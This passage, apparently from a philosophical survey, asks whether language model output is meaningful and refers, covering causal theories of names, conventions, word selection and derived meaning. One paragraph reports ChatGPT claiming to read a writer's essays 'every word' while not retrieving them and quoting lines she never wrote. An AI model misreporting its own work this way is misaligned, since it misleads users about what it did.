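Causal theories therefore need a fuller account of how people introduce and use a word. One proposal, which Koch takes from the philosopher Christian Nimtz, is that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples. It doesn't apply to oxygen, because oxygen is only an ingredient of that liquid. This works only if people had liquids in mind, or at least applied the word to liquids. But once they have settled what the word applies to, a newcomer doesn't have to settle it again. Children,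 for example, learn "water" without having any view about oxygen.

Mandelkern and Linzen could say the same about models. They describe the strings in the training text as having "histories of referential use", and people have a history of using "water" to refer to H2O and not to oxygen. This would be circular as an account of how "water" first came to refer, but not as an account of how a later user, whether a child or a model, acquires a reference that the word already has. Ostertag's argument is a strong objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but not a reason to treat models differently from people. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but doubts that either is the case.

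### Whether training passes names on

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training doesn't add a link to any chain. Someone might count how often the word "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books. Kant and A. J. Ayer expressed propositions in those books, but this makes no difference to the count. In Wheeler's view, training uses people's writing in the same way, merely as data about which sequences of words are probable.

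Wheeler contrasts this with a case in which a computer does preserve a name's reference. He and his son are both called Samuel, and they share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them because the message was generated from a form he filled in, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT has no such connection with the people it names, but he holds that its output can still be true because its designers built it to give true answers. He relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence, but the basic point that it predicts words is accurate.

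The comparison with counting is less convincing. Counting produces a number, whereas training produces a system that writes "Peano" where people writing about Peano would, because those people used that name. If they had called him something else, the model would too. The bank's computer doesn't treat "Samuel" as the name of a person either, since it only copies a string from a form. If copying can preserve reference without understanding, Wheeler needs to explain why a statistical process can't. An important difference is that the bank's message comes from a single form, while a model's output depends on a huge number of texts.

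Wheeler concludes that ChatGPT uses names more or less as if they were descriptions, and that it distinguishes people with the same name by what texts say about them. Suppose that nearly everything a model had read about "Peano" repeated Luke's mistake and attributed other facts about Gödel to Peano. If the model's "Peano" stood for whoever best fitted those texts, it would refer to Gödel, and the model's false claim about Peano would, awkwardly, become true.

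### Green's alternative

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), agrees with Koch that a model's names refer but thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial. Green doubts that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models learn by building vectors, which people presumably don't, and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Green also thinks Koch overlooks ordinary implicit intentions. If a woman told us she had no intention at all of referring to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

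Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim was only that developers build models to carry on people's use of words, by whatever mechanism. Models needn't do everything people do with words. Someone who could never recognise Obama, or who couldn't apologise or give warnings, could still refer to him. This answers the first objection well, but it doesn't address the woman who disclaims any intention, since Koch takes Green to agree about which intentions people need.

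Green's own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not they know what the words mean. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The words would have their usual meaning, and Green could say something true without knowing what it was. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same sentence, it would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the pattern arose. Since grammar greatly affects a model's output, Green infers that models perform phatic acts and that all their words have their usual meanings.

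Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention. Austin defined it as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and a person whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't performed a phatic act. Grammar also can't connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to have it, Koch hasn't referred to that person, however good Koch's English is.

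The made-up name is a decisive objection to relying on grammar alone. The cough is a weaker example, because the cougher's knowledge of English played no part in producing the sound, and a model's "go" isn't an accident of that kind. Koch has also argued that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke required, so it is hard to see why the design couldn't replace the one Austin required. Green could avoid the made-up name problem by requiring the particular word to come from the community's use of it, but then Green's account would depend on the word's history, as Koch's does.

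### Names with many bearers

Following a chain back to one person is harder when many people have the same name. In *Application*, a chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect for other reasons that Kripke's theory may not suit names in the output of AI systems. They ask what the output of a system called SmartCredit is about if some of the information in its network doesn't apply to the person we take the output to describe.

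Their alternative resembles an idea of the philosopher Gareth Evans. Marco Polo and others misunderstood what local people called "Madagascar" and applied the name to the island. The name now refers to the island, though nobody decided to rename anything. Evans's explanation was that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island.

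Cappelen and Dever apply a version of this rule to machines: a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information that the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote this version but deny that it shows that model output is meaningful. Koch sketches a similar rule and suggests that, for a language model, the information is roughly data about which words tend to appear around the name.

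The rule works well when nearly all the text containing a name comes from interest in one person. But millions of people are called Smith, and no single Smith is the dominant source of what a model has learned about the name. Green discusses a smaller case, "Aristotle", which could refer to the ancient philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green treats the name as ambiguous. In a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes it refers to the philosopher, and in one about Jackie Onassis it probably refers to the magnate. Sometimes nothing may determine which of them it refers to, but that happens with human speakers too. Cappelen and Dever could similarly allow a model to have several sets of information for one name, which is plausible because models represent "bat" differently in different contexts.

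This still leaves out people whom a user introduces in conversation. Suppose a user writes, "My friend Michael Jordan has a cough", and the model answers, "Michael should see a doctor if it lasts." The basketball player is the dominant source of the training text about "Michael Jordan", but the advice isn't about him, and the training text may not mention the friend at all. Kripke's theory handles this case better because the user's message links the friend to the answer. Koch allows for such links, and adds that the reference would be limited to that conversation because most models don't learn from their users' messages.

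The two theories can also give different results for Luke's message. Suppose whoever wrote Luke's article had read about Gödel's proof and accidentally wrote "Peano". Gödel would then be the source of almost everything Luke associates with the name, and on Evans's theory Luke's message might well be about Gödel, and true. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument starts from the judgement that the message is false, so someone who accepts that judgement can't simply switch to Evans's dominant-source rule to avoid the intention that Kripke's theory requires.

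### Words that nobody introduced by pointing

Baggio and Murphy think causal theories apply only to names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Words like "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but these don't lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at and named. Baggio and Murphy think these histories end in concepts, which people use to organise what they know and feel. Words like "here" and "them" don't fit causal theories either, because what they refer to changes from one occasion to the next.

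Koch argues that the class is larger than this. People can introduce a word by giving examples and extending it to everything of the same type, and the type doesn't have to be natural. Following Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch includes words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). That would cover many nouns, but Green points out that it would leave out words like "every", "not" and "might", because their meanings are hard to explain in terms of reference.

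This gap is serious because a sentence can't be true or false unless all its words contribute to its meaning. If a model outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," then even if "Peano" refers to Peano, the sentence is false only if the rest of it means what it does in English.

However, causal theories explain both how a word first gets its reference and how later users keep it. Only the first explanation depends on naming something or pointing at examples. People learn "not" from others, just as they learn names, and continue using it in the same way. If continuing an established use is enough for a model's "Peano" to keep its reference, it should also be enough for the model's "not" to keep its meaning. This doesn't explain how English speakers first gave "not" a meaning, but a model's output depends only on the fact that they did.

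## The rules of the language give the output its meaning

If carrying on an established use is enough for a word to keep its meaning, perhaps nothing in the mind of whoever produces the word affects what it means on that occasion. The output only has to consist of English words, and the conventions of English do the rest. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend a view of this kind. They begin with three claims that cannot all be true:

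1. The text that chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. A text is meaningful only if its producer had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbot text is meaningful, and some other philosophers reject the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić instead deny that meaning requires communicative intentions. They doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because training rewards text that raters like and may not reward conveying one particular proposition. But their argument about meaning does not depend on this doubt.

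They keep the claim that the text is meaningful because critics of chatbots need it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It output "I am actually reading them—every word", although it was not retrieving the essays, and it quoted lines she had not written. The obvious complaint is that ChatGPT produced false statements. If its output meant nothing, Guinzburg could complain only that readers were likely to find false statements in it. This case doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can reply that the statements are false within the readers' pretence, but it makes their description look roundabout.

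### Slips of the tongue

Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant has said something false and will lose the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. The word "rats" keeps its usual meaning, although the contestant didn't intend to say it. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word can have its ordinary meaning even when nobody intended to use it.

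In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child at school but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, and Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to reply that the message only seemed to mean something. This example is weaker evidence than the slip because the doctor did mean something by those words, though for a different reader. An intentionalist can say that "the test" referred to the child's test all along and that the nurse made an excusable mistake.

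An intentionalist can also answer the example of the slip. The contestant was trying to answer a question, in English, with a sentence about a family of animals, and only one word went wrong. A golfer who hits the ball into a pond has still played a shot, because he was swinging at it, whereas someone who accidentally kicks the ball has not. Perhaps "rats" counts as a word only because the contestant was trying to say something in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a general intention may be necessary to determine which language somebody is speaking. In an example Koch takes from the philosopher John Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass as a German by reciting a line of German that he doesn't understand. Koch thinks that the soldier uses German only if he intends his sounds to count as a German sentence.

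This reply succeeds against the examples as they stand. Slips and the message in which Luke's phone changed "bear" to "beer" leave open whether a speaker must intend to use the language at all. So does Miller's counterexample in *Words Without Intentions*, in which somebody utters a word without intending to utter that specific word.

A less promising reply credits the contestant with several intentions and picks one that fits the words that came out. *Proximal intentions intentionalism* criticizes a similar reply about speakers who point at the wrong object. Choosing whichever intention gives the right result is ad hoc, unless there is a general reason why that intention is the one that counts.

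Sleep talking is a better test, because a sleeper may not be trying to tell anyone anything. If a sleeper mumbles "Paris is in Spain", it seems natural to say that they have uttered a false English sentence. An intentionalist could say that the sleeper has some kind of intention, or deny that the mumbling means anything. Neither answer is absurd, but neither is very attractive. Still, the sleeper learned English by using it intentionally, so the example doesn't settle whether a machine could also produce a false sentence without intending anything.

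The slip is also awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions. On that account, Sita's "bat" refers to the animal because her concept of the animal led her to say the word. The contestant's concept of cats led to "rats", but the sentence is not about cats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the contestant also has an implicit belief about what "rats" means. But then a belief about a convention, not the intention, explains the sentence's meaning.

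### Which word somebody has produced

If conventions give words their meanings, we need to know when a sound or mark is an occurrence of a particular word. Its form alone doesn't determine which word it is, if any. "Capital" and "Capitol" sound alike, a misspelled word is still that word, and a gust of wind could make a noise like "Spain". The philosopher David Kaplan thought the speaker's intention determines this, so a person who sincerely intends to repeat a word does utter that word. In *Just Words*, Stojnić (2021) appeals instead to a step in the production of speech.

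Psychologists who study speech production think that a speaker starts with a concept to express. The concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental lexicon, a network that stores what the speaker knows about words. Activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" but also "cat", "bark" and "bone". The speaker selects the most active entry and, in later stages, works out its grammatical form, its sounds and the movements needed to pronounce it. Different slips happen at different stages. Someone who says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket" has selected the wrong entry, while someone who says "fig beet" instead of "big feet" has selected the right entries but swapped their first sounds.

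According to Stojnić, the selected entry determines which word the speaker has produced, so the first speaker has said "bat" and the second has said "big feet" but mispronounced it. Speakers can't observe or fully control this process. Miller quotes Stojnić's remark that, even if we call the selection intentional, it is implausible that a single intention both determines the word and is transparent to the speaker.

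We also need to know when entries in two people's heads are entries for the same word. According to Stojnić, they are if a chain of speakers connects both entries to the occasion when somebody coined the word. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means a noise are therefore different words with the same spelling. The first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

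Stone and Stojnić treat Kripke's aardvark in the same way. They argue that its owner has coined a new name with the same spelling as the emperor's. They point out that nobody can use "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" to talk about both the emperor and the pet. If the aardvark has a name of its own, we don't need an intention to explain why the emperor's name still refers to the emperor. We must also explain when somebody has coined a name and what it refers to, and Stone and Stojnić think that the circumstances determine both, not the coiner's intention.

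In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in the window and takes it for an animal. They conclude that what she says is false. The same conclusion follows from this account, because her concept of the animal activated the word for the animal. Word selection therefore explains their best example of an intention determining meaning as well as the intention does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another example that is harder for Stojnić. Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker means, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that her "bat" means whatever the original speaker's did. But Sita has entries for both words, and nothing she knows favours either of them. Stojnić could appeal to the history of this particular use, which leads back to the person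 Sita overheard, but then that history would determine what her "bat" means, which selection was supposed to do.

### Word selection in a model

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also acquire and select words. At the start of training, a model's vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary slightly and at random. When "racket" occurs near "tennis" or "serve", training pushes its vector in a direction that helps the model predict other words about sport. When it occurs near "din" or "banging", training pushes the vector in another direction. Eventually the model has distinct patterns for the two words spelled "racket", and these patterns affect what it writes. Children can learn a word much faster, but they also have to infer from what they hear whether they have heard a new word or a new use of an old one.

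These patterns get the right history from the training text, where people wrote "racket" as part of the chains that lead back to Arabic and Middle English. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a model normally outputs English words, and that the ants' track contains none because no such process produced it. They allow for exceptions, since some unusual tokens can make a model malfunction, and it might then output the wrong word or no word at all.

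The evidence that a model selects one "racket" rather than the other is less direct than this suggests. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of word senses in BERT, but, as with "bat", telling apart the senses of a word already in the text doesn't show that a model selects one of the two words before it writes "racket". The two words are also spelled the same, so they normally have the same tokens. Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which item a model has selected. This difficulty matters less for "Madrid" in a sentence about Spain than for an ambiguous word with little context.

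Random sampling, which counts against crediting a model with intentions, is not a problem for this view. Suppose a model gives "Cats" a probability of 95% and "Rats" a probability of 1%, and the system draws "Rats". If the sentence continues "belong to the family Felidae", it is false, just as the contestant's was. The contestant's wrong word came from their own mental network and the model's came from a random draw, but that difference does not seem to stop "Rats" from being an English word.

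Stone and Stojnić, whose slogan is "Language is meaningful", call meaning "a low bar". They imagine three machines that could have produced ChatGPT's side of the conversation with Guinzburg. One secretly passes the messages to a large team of people, another stitches together passages from existing texts using simple paraphrasing rules, and the third is an actual chatbot. They hold that the sentences would mean the same in all three cases, even though the stitching program obviously has no mind.

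The slogan is too simple for one kind of case. Suppose a toddler pushes fridge magnets around and happens to produce the row "rain is dry". A factory printed an English word on each magnet, but it is doubtful that the row is a false statement about rain. Stone and Stojnić can exclude this case because they also require output to be organized like conversation, for example by answering questions and correcting earlier statements. The stitched passages and the chatbot's replies are organized in this way, but the toddler's row is not. So meaningful words form a meaningful sentence only if something sensitive to the language put them together.

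### Chess moves, borders and weddings

On David Lewis's account, people who take part in a convention have beliefs and preferences about what others do. Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot's output can have meaning because designers built the chatbot to act in accordance with the conventions of English. They don't claim that the chatbot takes part in those conventions. They compare it to a chess program, which chooses moves by calculation and doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess. We still count the program's output as moves, and some of them as creative.

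The comparison shows that rules people made can apply to what a machine does. But if the wind blows a pawn forward two squares, that isn't a move. The program's output counts as a move partly because people set up a game in which it would, so people's intentions still play a role even if none lies behind the particular move. Chess moves also don't have to be about anything, whereas the conventions of English connect "Madrid" with a city. Stone and Stojnić can reasonably reply that this connection is itself one of the conventions, so an occurrence that counts as the English word "Madrid" names the city. But the argument then depends on their account of what counts as an English word, which the chess comparison doesn't support.

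A more general worry is that English has its rules only because people have had intentions, so it may seem odd that the rules could apply to text produced without any. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, follows the philosopher Emma Borg in answering that a convention may require intentions to get started without requiring one each time somebody follows it. Green's example of how use can change a convention is "beg the question", which so many people have used to mean "raise the question" that it now has that meaning too, though no single speaker could have made the change.

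Other conventions show that a rule that owes its existence to intentions may or may not require one when it applies. Governments create maritime borders, but an empty boat that drifts across one has still entered another country's waters. The rules for weddings do require an intention, so a sleepwalker who says "I do" at an altar has not got married. The slip about rats suggests that word meaning is more like the border, since "rats" meant rats whatever the contestant intended. An intentionalist can still insist that only someone who is trying to speak English comes under its rules, but that claim needs a separate argument.

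### What words are for

Grindrod thinks that much of the debate has relied on the wrong theories. Philosophers have often asked whether models satisfy theories of how mental states come to be about things, and Grindrod suspects that training a model only to predict words is not enough to satisfy them. Grindrod argues that models do better on two theories of language, which explain how an utterance gets its meaning when a meaningful language already exists.

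Gareth Evans's later work distinguishes the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal with the named person or thing directly, can recognize it, and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on that information when they use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that models are also consumers of names, since they store a great deal of information about the things people name and can rephrase and expand on it when asked. Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 gave promising results when researchers tested whether the models could tell from a text if a name belonged to a person, a place or an organization.

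Grindrod adds that models are only ever consumers. This was a fair description of systems that process only text, but it is less clearly true of a system that can examine photographs. Using Evans in this way is also difficult because he thought that speakers must show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. He required this mainly to deal with names that have several bearers. Grindrod drops the requirement and suggests, following the philosopher Eliot Michaelson, that later parts of a text may settle which bearer a name refers to. If a model writes about Aristotle and then mentions his yacht, that may be enough to make the name refer to Aristotle Onassis rather than the philosopher. This solution doesn't work if the output is a single name and the conversation stops there.

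The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers, which she calls their stabilizing function. If nobody ever benefited from treating "Look out!" as a warning, hearers would stop responding to it and speakers would stop saying it. Declarative sentences have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. They do this by corresponding to possible states of affairs, which gives them truth conditions. A thing can have a function without performing it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts pumped blood in the past. Similarly, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" keeps its function even when the speaker has no particular thought and the hearer learns nothing.

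An occurrence of a word has the word's function only if that function helps explain why the word appeared again. The ants' track is a coincidence, so the function of "Peano" does not help explain it. Models learn from a vast record of people using words for their purposes. Grindrod argues that training makes a model sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word, so the word's function is part of why the model produces it. Grindrod says this is not true of a program that simply chooses the word that most often follows the previous one, because the program's analysis is too shallow.

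The theory probably doesn't support that distinction. "Madrid" often follows "in" because people have found it useful to talk about being in Madrid. The word's function therefore also helps explain the simple program's output, though less fully, and the difference between that program and a modern model seems to be one of degree. Grindrod concedes that the function plays a different part in models than in people, since it works through a statistical analysis of past use. Later training comes closer to Millikan's picture, because people rate the answers, and the answers' effect on readers then helps explain what the model produces.

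Grindrod also imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language with no connection to anything in the world. The model would probably predict the language's next tokens very well. Grindrod uses the example to argue that predicting well doesn't give a model mental states about the world, but it also illustrates Millikan's theory. The artificial expressions have never done anything for anyone, so they have no functions for the model to pass on. The same kind of network trained on English would produce words that do have functions. Wheeler uses Millikan differently in *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), attributing the function to the model as a whole and tracing it to the designers' intentions rather than the history of the words.

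### Two sources of meaning

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp thinks that people's words get their meaning from two sources and a model's words from only one. Pepp borrows two terms from Kaplan to describe them. On a "subjectivist" theory, an utterance gets its meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces it. On a "consumerist" theory, it gets its meaning from the language, whatever its users believe or intend. (Kaplan's term applies to anyone who takes words from a language ready-made, so Evans's producers are consumers in this sense too.) Pepp argues that people conclude the meaning of model output is an illusion because they consider only the subjectivist source and overlook the consumerist one, which model output still has.

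This leaves a difference between Luke's message about Peano and the same sentence from a model, since only Luke's has both kinds of meaning. Stone and Stojnić would agree that Luke meant something and that the model may not have, but they would treat this as a difference in what the speaker meant, not in what the sentence means. For the quiz contestant, Pepp's two sources of meaning would presumably give different results, since the speaker's mind would make the sentence about cats and the language would make it about rats. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence is simply about rats. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, places Pepp among philosophers who reject Kripke's view that a name refers, on a given occasion, because that use traces back to the name's introduction. So Pepp, unlike Stone and Stojnić, does not explain the reference of people's names by the history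 of the word.

The disagreement makes little difference to the sentence about Peano. If English alone can give the model's words their meanings, the sentence is false, whether or not it would have had a further meaning if a person had used it. Grindrod similarly ends by suggesting that communicative intentions may be "one route to meaning" and that models' words get their meaning by another. The two routes are harder to separate for a word like "that", because English gives it no fixed referent and a model may lack the gestures and shared surroundings that often determine the referent in theories without intentions.

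## The output borrows its meaning from authors and designers

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare gives the year of his birth, even though the photocopier doesn't mean anything by it. The copy has derived meaning, which is meaning that a text or device gets only from people. A language model's sentences could be true or false in the same way, with the necessary intentions coming from the people who wrote its training text or from those who built it.

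### Copies and instruments

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that a copy can refer even if nobody supervises the copying. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because an author used the original word to refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that model output means anything, agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. But they add that the original must mean something and the copying must preserve its meaning. A photograph of the ants' track would mean no more than the track does, and someone who copied out Carson's book carelessly enough could lose what she meant.

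*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* counts "The temperature is 70.3 F" on a thermostat as true, even though nobody wrote the message beforehand, because people designed thermostats to state truths about the temperature. A bank's "Message for SAMUEL" also refers to one of two men, though nobody at the bank had either in mind. Wheeler's explanation is that the bank and its customers share the intention that the name on such a message should refer to a particular customer.

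### New sentences from old words

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea "bibliotechnism". On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must derive from people. The difficulty is that models, unlike photocopiers, produce sentences that nobody has written before.

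Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty by considering simpler programs. A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand will reproduce passages of its training text, so it is in effect a copier. Another program picks single words from the text at random. If it picks "Shakespeare", it has copied a word that referred to the poet, so the copy refers to him too. Its output will nearly always be gibberish, but very rarely it will be "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald hold that this string means nothing as a whole, because its words came together by accident.

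A third program takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with a random name from its training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might output "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written that sentence, but it seems meaningful and false. The name comes from one text and the structure from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure.

Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if somebody could understand an occurrence of it in line with English conventions. They argue that models are causally sensitive to this property, because models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.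 Factual mistakes don't count against this, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible.

If they are right, a model's sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false even if no author ever wrote that sentence. The ants' track is intelligible too, but it means nothing because the ants were not responding to any English text.

But the comparison with copying is loose. The program that picks random words copies one occurrence of a word each time. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit a huge number of occurrences, and the model's output doesn't reproduce any one of them. This hardly matters for "Shakespeare", but it leaves open which Smith a model's "Smith" comes from. It is also unclear how sensitive a program must be to the preceding words for its sentences to mean something. Lederman and Mahowald think that if a program chooses each word by looking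 only at the one before, its "Shakespeare wrote plays" probably isn't a meaningful sentence, because only "wrote" connects the first word to the last.

### The same patterns with different meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that normally accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. Training a model on gibberish changes both the text's intelligibility and its patterns, so it can't show which one matters. To separate them, they imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If this community had produced text with exactly the same patterns as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same parameters and give the same outputs as one trained on English, despite the difference in meaning.

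That seems right about a model that learns only from text, but a photocopier would fail the same test. If Carson had written the same strings in English*, the copier would have responded to the ink in the same way, and the copy would have had the English* meaning. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, they can't require the copying process to respond to meaning. The process only has to preserve the patterns, and the authors' language can account for the difference in meaning.

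Putnam's Twin Earth example supports this reply. People there have the same beliefs about "water" as we do, but their word refers to a different liquid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism about reference, so they should allow that two models with identical weights could also produce words that refer to different things.

The thought experiment also changes what the text means but leaves it intelligible, because speakers of English* understand their texts as well as we understand ours. Lederman and Mahowald can say that a model is sensitive to whether text makes sense, but not to what it means.

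Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the notion of intelligibility is either too weak or too strong. If a reader may use the conventions of any possible language, every string is intelligible, and the output has only the "ersatz meaning" that readers give it by pretending. If the reader's interpretation must match the producer's, no model output is intelligible, because the model has no interpretation to match. But Lederman and Mahowald specify English and require only that a reader could follow its conventions. They agree that intelligibility isn't enough for meaning, so they also require a causal connection with people's writing.

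A better objection is that a copier reproduces whole sentences that someone wrote. Carson decided what to say in each sentence of *Silent Spring*, but no author decided what to say with "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence presumably gets its meaning from its words and the rules of English for combining them. If so, authors have supplied the language but not the message, and bibliotechnism comes close to the view that the conventions of English give model output its meaning. Stone and Stojnić, who defend that view, see no need to treat a chatbot's meanings as derived in a way that ours are not.

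### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald think that new names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism than new sentences. They asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, to pick a historical person and give only true facts about them, using a made-up name unrelated to the real one. The user would try to guess who the person was, so GPT-4 was never to reveal it. GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight" and described someone from the 18th century who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, played a critical role in the French Revolution and "became increasingly paranoid". This person was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794.

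Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. If GPT-4 did the task properly, no author had used that name for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses of the same name. They also propose a task in which a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The reference of these names would be even harder to explain, because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them. They give no results for the picture task, but they cite other research to argue that models could do it.

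On a standard theory, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for a particular thing. A model with intentions could do the same. Anyone who denies that models have intentions must either explain how names can be introduced without intentions or deny that models' new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that this problem is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in a sense that doesn't require consciousness.

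Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name could get its reference from other people's intentions instead. The people who rate a model's answers during training have intentions, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too. The user might also intend the name to refer to whoever the answer describes. To exclude this, they suppose that a program generates the same prompt at random, and they judge that the answer would still refer to Robespierre. But on their own account, a string that comes together by accident doesn't mean anything. The random prompt therefore wouldn't be a request, and it is less obvious that the model's answer to it would refer to anyone.

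They consider an appeal to readers' intentions more promising, but think it makes meaning too easy to achieve. Suppose a species of frog evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not have produced the English word.

Stone and Stojnić reply to the Marion Starlight argument by imagining a human friend who plays the same game. The friend gives nearly the same description as GPT-4 but has misremembered French history and is trying to describe Paul Barras, who helped to overthrow Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. If so, the friend's intention doesn't determine whom the name refers to, and a model might not need an intention either.

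The example is doubtful. Suppose we guess Robespierre and the friend says, "No, it was Barras." We would probably object that nobody executed Barras. We would then be assuming that "Marion Starlight" named Barras and that the friend said something false about him. The rules of the game support this assumption, since the player must pick a person first and then give true facts about that person. The friend also resembles Luke, whose "Peano" doesn't refer to Gödel even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

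In a better example from Stone and Stojnić, the friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. The sentence assigns the names, so "Ted" seems to name the rooster whatever the friend intended. A model could likewise introduce names by drawing two circles and writing "Zib is the upper circle", provided that "the upper circle" has its ordinary meaning. This would explain the names in the picture task without attributing an intention to the model.

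GPT-4's text doesn't define "Marion Starlight" so explicitly, but the name might have inherited its reference from "Robespierre". Authors have often used that name to refer to Robespierre, and GPT-4 presumably learned its facts about him from their texts. If a simple program replaced his name with "Marion Starlight" throughout an encyclopedia entry, the entry would still be about Robespierre, and nobody would credit the program with intentions. It is unknown whether GPT-4 did anything like this, but the possibility weakens the inference from GPT-4's use of a new name to its having an intention.

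The description could also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine with him. Readers may think of Robespierre mainly because he is the most famous of the three. If GPT-4 had selected him before it wrote the description, the name might refer to him even though the description fits others. Otherwise, the name may refer to nobody in particular. The text alone doesn't show which happened, so without evidence from inside the model, it is weak evidence of an intention.

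Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a more modest position, which accepts that most model output has derived meaning but denies that the names models invent do. This weakens bibliotechnism only slightly, because most of the names that models use already existed.

### What the makers had in mind

Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's output can be true because its designers built it to give true answers. To show that origins matter, he imagines an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, with no training on human writing. Its outputs would not be truths, just as, in Knapp and Michaels's example, a poem that waves leave on a beach would not be language.

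The accidental duplicate lacks both designers and training text, so the example doesn't show which of them a model needs. Lederman and Mahowald describe a case that separates the two. Team A builds a model to measure the probability of sentences for use in another application, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They think it would be odd to conclude that only Team B's model can produce meaningful text. If they are right, a model's sentences can have meaning even if its designers didn't intend it to answer questions truthfully.

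An example in Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) supports the same conclusion. A coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers will pass its shops. The engineers want the system to give false directions, but the directions still have their ordinary meaning, which is why they are false. Nickel says that such a system can be insincere in a sense, because its function is to state the fastest route and its designers deliberately made it fail. Wheeler could also appeal to the system's function, but he would then have to explain how a system can have the function of stating truths when its designers intended otherwise.

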